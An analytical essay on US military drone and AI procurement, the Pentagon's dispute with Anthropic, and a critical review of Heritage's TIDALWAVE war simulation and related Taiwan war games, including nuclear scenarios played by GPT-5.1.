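- Congress should give drone makers grants based on their output capacity and let them deduct interest and capital spending in full. It should also extend Pell Grants, the federal aid for poorer students, to more vocational training.
- The Pentagon should spend more on drone experiments, deployment and training, hire staff to approve new companies and models quickly, and consider admitting allied countries' drones to the Blue List.
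- The Labor Department should help vocational schools rebuild manufacturing skills, and sponsor a contest to deliver 1,000 drones that meet a military requirement.

In August 2026 Steckler wrote that Chinese makers together held over 80 percent of the world drone market and 90 percent of the US commercial market. Replicator, a Biden administration program, was meant to deliver thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025 but delivered only hundreds. Ukraine makes hundreds of thousands of drones a month. It is unclear how many models are on the Blue List as of December 2026.

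The Pentagon has made some progress. SpektreWorks, which has perhaps 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for an attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed, and US forces were flying it in combat less than a year later. Steckler also reports that a Ukrainian company with a British partner won the first phase of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance competition by more than ten points out of 100. This result supports Jernigan's request to admit allied drones.

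Jernigan also supports the ban on Chinese drones, which makes it hard to buy drones in large numbers. Steckler quotes a manufacturer who says drones cost 100 times more to build in the United States because of limits on Chinese components. Tax deductions are unlikely to close a gap that large. Many Blue List drones contain Chinese motors, batteries and controllers despite the limits.

### Heritage's budget papers

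Jernigan also co-wrote two Heritage papers on the 2027 defense budget with Wilson Beaver, Brent Sadler and others. These papers give much less space to drones and almost none to AI.

Heritage Foundation's *Conservative Priorities for the 2027 Defense Budget* (2025) mentions AI twice. It recommends AI-powered sensors for intelligence and surveillance, and it suggests that savings from cutting "non-defense" research could go to AI, among other technologies. It gives no sum for either. Most of the savings it identifies would come from military medical research, which cost almost $1 billion in fiscal 2025. For ships, by contrast, it proposes $150 billion for a bulk purchase of warships and $10 billion for a new public shipyard.

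In March 2026, *President Trump's Potential $1.5 Trillion Defense Budget* (Beaver 2026) also put ships and planes first. Three months later, the Heritage Foundation's *President Trump's FY 2027 Defense Budget Request* (2026) backed the president's request for $1.45 trillion. The items it highlights include $2.7 billion for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which are crewless jets that fly alongside fighters, and $1.9 billion for the Army's defenses against small drones. The shipbuilding request is $65.8 billion.

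None of the paper's 12 recommendations to Congress concerns AI. The paper uses TIDALWAVE's figures for supply ships, but not that report's advice on adopting AI. Steckler reports that the Pentagon also requested $4.2 billion for AI infrastructure, which the Heritage paper does not discuss.

Heritage analysts favor a force far different from Hegseth's "AI-first" one and are wary of replacing crewed equipment. They write that spending on unmanned systems "cannot come at the expense of" crewed warships, and they see the air campaign over Iran as proof that crewed fighters and bombers still matter. But they also want Congress to repay the Marine Corps for 6,000 one-way attack drones, many of which other forces used against Iran, and to buy more low-cost weapons for shooting drones down.

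The Heritage Foundation paper endorses the administration's acquisition reforms, including the Army's move from funding single programs to funding groups of related capabilities, which should let the Army switch to newer drones sooner. But the paper's main remedy for slow production is bigger orders. It argues that manufacturers will expand only if the Pentagon orders more than they can currently make, and it urges Congress to commit to purchases over several years. This makes sense for missiles, whose designs are stable, but it is riskier for drones and AI, because the Pentagon could be committed to buying a model for years when it becomes obsolete within months.

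### Prices and testing

Critics of faster buying doubt that safeguards are the reason the Pentagon buys slowly. *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* (Toh and Gledhill, 2025) examined the defense policy bills then before Congress. Toh works at the Brennan Center for Justice and Gledhill at the Stimson Center, two research groups that often criticize Pentagon spending.

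A 1962 law requires contractors to certify their costs on larger contracts, so that the Pentagon can tell whether a price is fair. Congress has raised the threshold from $100,000 to $2 million, and the bills would have raised it to $10 million. Commercial products are exempt on the theory that competition keeps their prices down. The Senate bill would have extended this exemption to everything sold by "nontraditional" defense contractors, including products customized for the military. But only a few companies make the most advanced AI models, so officials have few prices to compare.

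Toh and Gledhill cite TransDigm, a parts supplier that kept 95 percent of its military contracts below the threshold for certified cost data. The Pentagon's inspector general found that the company had made $20.8 million in excess profits. Toh and Gledhill also note that the vast majority of Pentagon contracts already don't require this data, so the requirement can't explain most delays.

Toh and Gledhill's example of weak testing is an augmented-reality headset. In 2018 the Army used a fast-track procedure to sign an agreement with Microsoft worth up to $22 billion. Four years later, auditors found that officials had not defined the minimum that soldiers would accept. By October 2025 the Army had spent $1.5 billion without choosing an effective prototype. The Senate bill would have let companies do more of their own testing. Toh and Gledhill wrote before Congress settled the final law, but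 the Pentagon had already cut its testing office's staff by nearly 74 percent and its budget by 80 percent in May 2025, Steckler reports.

The Brennan Center for Justice's *The Business of Military AI* adds that technology companies are gaining influence over how the Pentagon tests and oversees the products they sell. The center notes that autonomous drones from American start-ups were error-prone in Ukraine and that Russian forces could jam them with fairly basic techniques.

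Little of this is a reason not to let a colonel buy a $2,000 drone, which is far below any price threshold. Steckler agrees that units can test cheap drones themselves. Ukraine has cut its approval time for unmanned systems from a year or two to as little as two weeks, and one soldier told him that if something goes wrong, "we simply stop using it". That approach is more dangerous with a weapon that chooses its own targets, because its first mistake could kill the wrong people.

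Jernigan asks for quicker approvals, but by his own account, the drones that failed in Alaska were among the models on the Blue List. Approving more models faster could therefore add more drones that don't work. The Army learned of the failures because it held a realistic test.

Slow testing also has drawbacks. The Navy awarded the contract for the Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, in 2012. The aircraft first flew a year later, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019 and decided to retire it in 2024. Steckler treats testing as one of eight barriers to adoption, along with technical problems, military culture, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, integration into units and human oversight. Heritage's proposals deal mainly with bureaucracy and industry.

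Buying faster would not have solved some of the problems Steckler saw as an Army aviation officer. From 2014 the Army paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones that couldn't keep up with them. Units began leaving the drones behind when they deployed, but the Army kept the pairing until 2025 and named his squadron its best aviation battalion in 2021, partly for persisting with it. In 2024 a Navy captain fighting Houthi forces off Yemen delayed installing an AI update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Steckler wants the Pentagon to modernize testing instead of making deep cuts to it, since troops won't use systems they don't trust. If he is right, cutting tests could slow adoption.

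### The Anthropic dispute

The Pentagon also needs suppliers to accept its terms. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its rules for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Hegseth's January strategy demanded "any lawful use" language in AI contracts, and he then gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree. The company refused on February 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the later court opinion.

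The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about who should set limits on military AI. According to *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026), the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, argued that the military could not let a company set its rules. Anthropic wanted assurances that the law alone does not provide. Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons after review, so a contract for any lawful use would allow them too.

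On February 27 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Timeline of the Anthropic Pentagon Dispute*. The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days, while the military was using it extensively in the Iran war. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that some officials privately thought the US was perhaps 6 to 12 months ahead of China in using AI for defense, and that Anthropic was a big reason.

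Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal designations. In August a federal judge in California struck one down as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, 2–1. The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for judging that Claude's continued use in its systems posed a national security risk.

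Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Vincent (2026) reported in October that seventeen former officials supported the company in a brief warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. There is no sign of a decision since, so Anthropic remains shut out of Pentagon work.

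Other AI companies have signed agreements for classified systems, but Toh and Mullins wrote in October that it was unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate replacement for Claude. Some contractual limits also remain. One of the new suppliers said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Pentagon to use AI on classified systems after tech deals* (2026).

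The dispute is awkward for anyone who wants the Pentagon to adopt AI quickly, because Hegseth chose to give up a model his forces were already using in a war. He could argue that relying on a supplier that can forbid lawful missions would cause worse delays later. Searches found no Heritage analyst commenting on the dispute.

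## War with China and the TIDALWAVE simulation

Heritage's defense analysts want the Pentagon to hurry mainly because they expect a war with China. "We believe a war is coming," Robert Greenway told The Daily Signal, a news site that Heritage founded, when his center published TIDALWAVE in January 2026. He and his colleagues cite a US intelligence assessment that Xi Jinping told his military to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027. This gives Heritage a date to measure American preparations against, though an order to be ready does not mean Xi has decided to attack.

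### Heritage on China's military AI

Heritage's main texts on a war with China contain little about how the People's Liberation Army (PLA) uses AI. The summary of Heritage's *Winning the New Cold War* (2023) lists what the United States needs to prevail, including economic growth, stronger partnerships, resilient supply chains, military deterrence and energy independence, but the list doesn't include AI. Jernigan's comparison of Chinese and American drones is about factories. TIDALWAVE's conclusions treat AI as a tool for American analysts and mention an adversary's use of it only in a general warning. TIDALWAVE also recommends restricting exports of components that China needs for its weapons, such as missile guidance parts, but doesn't name AI chips among them. Heritage may say more about the PLA's use of AI in its work on chip exports.

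Mayer's *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (2025) reports that China's National Defense University made "intelligentized" warfare its main model of future conflict in a 2020 strategy text. The term covers AI, autonomous systems, big data and efforts to influence what people believe. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* describes how it uses AI war games and predictive models to make up for its lack of experience. The institute thinks this could backfire, because officers who are afraid to contradict their leaders may feed the systems flattering data, and an enemy could jam or deceive the systems. It offers no evidence that this has happened. It also objects that simulations leave out the chaos of real combat, but American simulations do too.

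### How TIDALWAVE works

TIDALWAVE is named after a 1943 American air raid on the oil refineries at Ploesti, Romania, which was meant to deprive Germany of fuel. Greenway's team spent about a year on the 375-page study. They wanted to know when each side would no longer be able to supply its forces with fuel and critical ammunition. They also asked which existing US programs should change, what new ones the military needs, and which Chinese weaknesses the United States could exploit.

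AI did much of the research for TIDALWAVE, and people designed the simulation. In *Chapter 2*, Gustafson (2026) explains that a company called The Watch ran AI agents built on commercial models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. The agents found documents, extracted figures such as fuel use per flying hour, and flagged contradictions. The agents and analysts worked through more than 7,000 sources together. Other agents checked drafts for claims that the cited source did not support. The analysts set the questions, built the model's structure, chose its assumptions and made the final judgments. They either removed claims they could not verify or labeled them as assumptions.

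The core of the simulation is an Excel workbook with four linked models, covering US fuel, US munitions, Chinese fuel and Chinese munitions. The models are linked so that when a ship sinks, it stops using both fuel and missiles. The workbook simulates 365 days one at a time, with major combat starting on Day 30. For each day, it adds production and deliveries to the stocks, subtracts what the forces use and what the enemy destroys, and records any unmet demand. The analysts estimated fuel use from the number of ships and aircraft and how much each burns. They estimated munitions use from the number of missions, the rules for how many shots to fire and the chance that a shot destroys its target.

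The four scenarios combine high or low "pressure" from each side. Under high pressure, China starts with an oil reserve of 1.2 billion barrels and diverts 30 percent of civilian fuel to the PLA. Under low pressure, it starts with half that reserve and diverts 15 percent. Under high pressure, the United States stops 50 percent of China's crude imports and 80 percent of its oil tankers. Under low pressure, it starts blocking imports later, lets the blocked share fall to 25 percent, and stops 40 percent of the tankers. Both sides apply high pressure in Scenario A and low pressure in Scenario C. Only the United States applies high pressure in Scenario B, and only China does in Scenario D.

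### Missiles and launchers

An example with invented numbers shows why the links between the models matter. A force that has 1,000 missiles, fires 30 a day and receives 5 replacements a day loses 25 a day from its stock and runs out after 40 days. If the enemy destroys half the force's launchers after Day 10, the force has 750 missiles left but can fire only 15 a day. Its stock then shrinks by 10 a day and lasts until Day 85, more than twice as long, because the force has fewer launchers.

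In the most intense scenarios, the enemy destroys US ships and aircraft so quickly that some missiles are never fired. The Heritage Foundation's *Chapter 6* (2026), on US munitions, calls this the "Launcher Paradox". In the simulation, the Navy loses about 73 percent of its F/A-18E fighters. *Executive Summary* (Greenway and Gustafson, 2026) concludes that losing ships and aircraft limits combat power more than running out of munitions does. Where more ships and aircraft survive, munitions do run out, and fuel becomes the main limit on how long the remaining forces can fight.

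The first finding in the Heritage Foundation's press release *Heritage Unveils “TIDALWAVE”* (2026) is that the United States reaches culmination in less than half the time China does. Culmination is the point at which a force can't continue operating for lack of platforms, ammunition or fuel. The release adds that critical US munitions start to run out within 5–7 days and are exhausted within 35–40 days in most scenarios. China's critical munitions start to run down after 20–30 days of major combat, but substitutes keep it supplied for months.

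These figures are not all measured from the same day. In the munitions chapter, air-to-air missiles at forward bases run out around Day 35 to 40, which is only 5 to 10 days after major combat begins. The Chinese figure of 20–30 days is measured from the start of major combat. Heritage therefore found that US supplies run out sooner, although comparing 35–40 days with 20–30 would suggest the opposite.

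The choice of emphasis also affects what the Pentagon should buy. If the enemy destroys the launchers first, extra missiles will go unused, and money for aircraft shelters, dispersed bases and missile defense might do more good. The munitions chapter suggests such measures, but none of the 12 main recommendations is chiefly about protecting ships and aircraft, while a strategic ammunition reserve is second. CSIS's *Is the United States Prepared for a War with China?*, written after the 2026 Iran war, similarly argues that a focus on munitions alone misses other problems, including base defense.

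Still, Heritage has good reason to worry about ammunition. Interceptor missiles protect bases and ships, so a shortage increases losses. The war with Iran also used up many missiles, including Tomahawk cruise missiles and Patriot interceptors. According to CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, replacements will take years to arrive even if Congress approves the president's 2027 request. TIDALWAVE uses US forces as they stood in late 2025, so it probably overstates current stocks of some missiles.

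Greenway and Gustafson conclude that the United States would fail in every scenario to prevent severe economic damage. This finding, one of the study's gloomiest, doesn't depend on the simulation, because every scenario begins with an invasion of Taiwan, which they assume would close sea lanes and probably wreck important industries. Heritage Foundation's *Foreword* (2026) gives a cost of about $10 trillion, which is a Bloomberg estimate from 2024. The finding is a reasonable argument for deterring a war.

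### How far to trust the results

Greenway and Gustafson describe TIDALWAVE as a way to find vulnerabilities and "not strictly as a predictive forecasting tool". They script the pace of operations in advance, so neither side's commanders adapt during a run. Real commanders short of missiles might save them for the most important targets or pull back. Analysts could change such choices, but only between runs.

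The modelers also did not let US forces attack China's strategic petroleum reserve. Greenway and Gustafson acknowledge that this is why China's fuel lasts in several scenarios, so the finding that China can fight more than twice as long may partly reflect this restriction. But the model also leaves out attacks on the US mainland and the fuel that forces would burn on their way to the Pacific, which makes the United States look stronger than it would be.

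TIDALWAVE did not fully model US allies. It judges that they would not dramatically change the outcome, but with low confidence, meaning that the judgment rests on limited or questionable information. Greenway nonetheless told The Daily Signal that allies need to play a larger role.

Some of the study's numbers don't match. The munitions chapter puts the US stock of Long-Range Anti-Ship Missiles (LRASMs) at fewer than 250 operational missiles in one passage and fewer than 450 worldwide in another. Both could be true if many missiles are not operational, but the chapter doesn't explain the difference. In Scenario B, US forces want 880 LRASMs in the first five days of major operations. At that rate, the stock would run out early under either figure, after about a day and a half with 250 missiles or two and a half days with 450. The date of general collapse is much less certain. The chapter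 puts it between Day 60 and Day 120, but says elsewhere that it could come in the first 30 to 60 days.

Gustafson says readers should treat the collapse dates as "conditional failure windows", which hold only if the inputs fall within the assumed ranges. The most uncertain inputs include Chinese reserves and wartime losses. About 11 percent of the study's 5,004 citations are to TIDALWAVE's own simulations and memoranda, which can't independently confirm its results.

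Outsiders can't check the whole study because the Trump administration asked Heritage to black out parts of it. Fox News reported that the stated aim was to keep an adversary from fixing its own weaknesses or exploiting American and allied ones. Heritage says it used only public information, and it gave authorized officials an unredacted copy. The request suggests that officials thought some of the compiled information was sensitive, but it doesn't show that they thought the model was right. A Pentagon spokesperson told Fox News that the department does not "endorse, validate, or adjudicate" outside analyses.

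A search found no independent review of TIDALWAVE. Its author, Greenway, discussed it in a March 2026 interview on a CSIS podcast, *Assessing China’s Wartime Sustainment*, but the interview did not test the model.

### The 2023 CSIS war game

In January 2023, CSIS published *The First Battle of the Next War*, the best-known public war game on an invasion of Taiwan. People played the commanders, and fixed rules determined the results of the fighting. The designers based some rules on past operations and others on weapons data, according to the report, which The Republic of Agora (2023) republished. For example, they estimated how many troops China could land by studying the landings at Normandy, Okinawa and the Falklands. They ran a base scenario with the most likely assumptions three times, then changed the assumptions to see which ones mattered. They ran the game more than 25 times in total,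 according to CSIS slides on the website of the House Select Committee on China.

CSIS found that the invasion failed in most runs, though the United States and its allies lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. This does not necessarily contradict Heritage's "catastrophic defeat", because the two projects measured different things. CSIS tested whether China could take Taiwan and simulated only the first weeks of the war, while TIDALWAVE estimates how long each side can keep its forces supplied over a year. A defender can run short first and still succeed if it has already sunk the invasion fleet. Heritage cites a CSIS calculation that US forces would use up key long-range missiles in less than a week, yet those forces still defeated most of the invasions in the CSIS games.

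TIDALWAVE covers a longer period than the CSIS war game and models fuel in much more detail, but the CSIS game had the advantage of players who could change their plans. The two are also not fully independent. TIDALWAVE used earlier war games as source material and then cited agreement with war games as a reason for confidence in its findings, but some of that agreement came from its inputs.

Heritage may also have misread one of those games. Its munitions chapter says that war games project the loss of 90 percent of allied aircraft on the ground in the opening attacks, and cites, among other sources, a news article about the CSIS game. CSIS found that 90 percent of the aircraft losses happened on the ground, which is a smaller claim. For example, if a force of 500 aircraft lost 200, 180 of those would have been lost on the ground, or 36 percent of the force. Fox News repeated the larger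 claim and attributed it to TIDALWAVE.

### What TIDALWAVE recommends on AI

Two of the study's 15 conclusions are about AI. Conclusion 10 is that AI and greater computing power can find weaknesses in complex systems quickly and continually, and that the United States must exploit these tools before an adversary gains an advantage. It calls for rigorous validation and expert review throughout. Conclusion 14 is that such methods are more valuable for more complex problems. Greenway and Gustafson give both conclusions high confidence.

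Greenway, Gustafson and Fein (2026) recommend that Congress fund models of the systems that supply adversaries' forces, using data at all levels of classification (Recommendation 9). They also recommend that the administration give agencies much more authority to overcome obstacles to new technology, and that Congress authorize more flexible computer systems (Recommendation 11). In *Chapter 7*, they put both recommendations in the lowest of their three priority tiers. This low ranking fits Heritage's budget papers, which hardly mention AI.

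The project gives recommendation 9 reasonable support. A think tank using public sources modeled four large supply systems in about a year, and officials considered some of the results too sensitive to publish. An intelligence agency with secret data could presumably do better. Greenway says the work would have been impossible without AI. That is plausible for collecting the data, but much less so for the daily arithmetic, which analysts could have done in a spreadsheet. Heritage does not say how often the AI agents made mistakes or how long the research would have taken without them.

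Conclusion 14 is harder to defend. One project can't show that AI becomes more useful as problems become more complex, because that would require comparing problems of different complexity. Complexity also makes mistakes harder to notice. Naval War College specialists writing in War on the Rocks agree that technology has many benefits for war games but deny that more technology necessarily makes the analysis more rigorous.

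TIDALWAVE provides the least support for recommendation 11. Greenway and colleagues argue that the government takes longer to approve a new tool than the tool stays useful, which they call a "doom loop". They may be right, but they don't say how long approval takes or name a tool that was outdated by the time it was approved. Heritage built its simulation outside government, so it never had to go through that approval process. Greenway and colleagues also argue for wide access to AI because it "learns" from its users. The commercial models they used don't retrain themselves after each conversation, although users do get better at using them.

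Some of this was already happening. Hegseth's AI strategy, issued 11 days earlier, required quick access to new models. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, describes war games in which officers try out language models in an unclassified setting. But the administration's February ban on Anthropic's products, some of which TIDALWAVE had used, created a new obstacle.

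Greenway and colleagues also don't explain which obstacles an agency should remove under Recommendation 11 and which it should keep. Conclusion 10 calls for validation and expert review, and Heritage's analysts checked AI output at every stage, but in a government agency such checks are part of what makes approval slow.

The timetable also weakens the case for urgency. Anna Gustafson told The Daily Signal that fixing the problems TIDALWAVE identified would take three to five years and cost about $300 billion. Even if work had begun at once, it would have finished between 2029 and 2031. If China attacked in 2027, most of the new ships and fuel depots would come too late, so the recommendations make the most sense if war is further away than Heritage fears.

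### Azure Dragon

TIDALWAVE leaves out nuclear weapons, which Heritage took up in a follow-up called Azure Dragon. *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* (Keay and Peters 2026) describes an October 2025 game in which 15 participants played a war over Taiwan set in 2030. The American team used nuclear weapons in the last of four turns, when it had almost run out of precision munitions and jet fuel. The Chinese team said it would have kept fighting and might have retaliated against air bases in the United States. Keay and Peters then had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play both sides of similar wars, with 100 runs for each of four settings, and reported the results in *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability* (2026). In the baseline, China won 32 percent of the runs and the United States won 21 percent. With a larger American arsenal of shorter-range nuclear weapons, the United States won 35 percent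 and China 19 percent. When the United States used nuclear weapons early, it won about a quarter of the runs, but 13.7 percent ended in an all-out nuclear exchange, the highest share in any setting.

These percentages measure how GPT-5.1 continues a story. The model's instructions included Keay and Peters's own theory of escalation, so the runs' agreement with that theory is weak evidence for it. An improvement from 21 wins to about 25 in 100 runs could easily be chance, and 100 runs can't produce 13.7 percent without some further calculation that the paper doesn't explain. By contrast, George Mason University's National Security Institute asked NATO defense attachés and outside experts on Russia to judge whether its AI adversary behaved plausibly (*Playing the Adversary*, 2026). CSIS (2024) ran nuclear war games over Taiwan with human players. It did not estimate how likely nuclear use was,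 and it compared initiating nuclear use to a roll of the dice. Keay and Peters conclude that using nuclear weapons first may be America's "only viable option" to make up for weak conventional forces, although in their own runs the United States did better with a larger arsenal than with an early strike.
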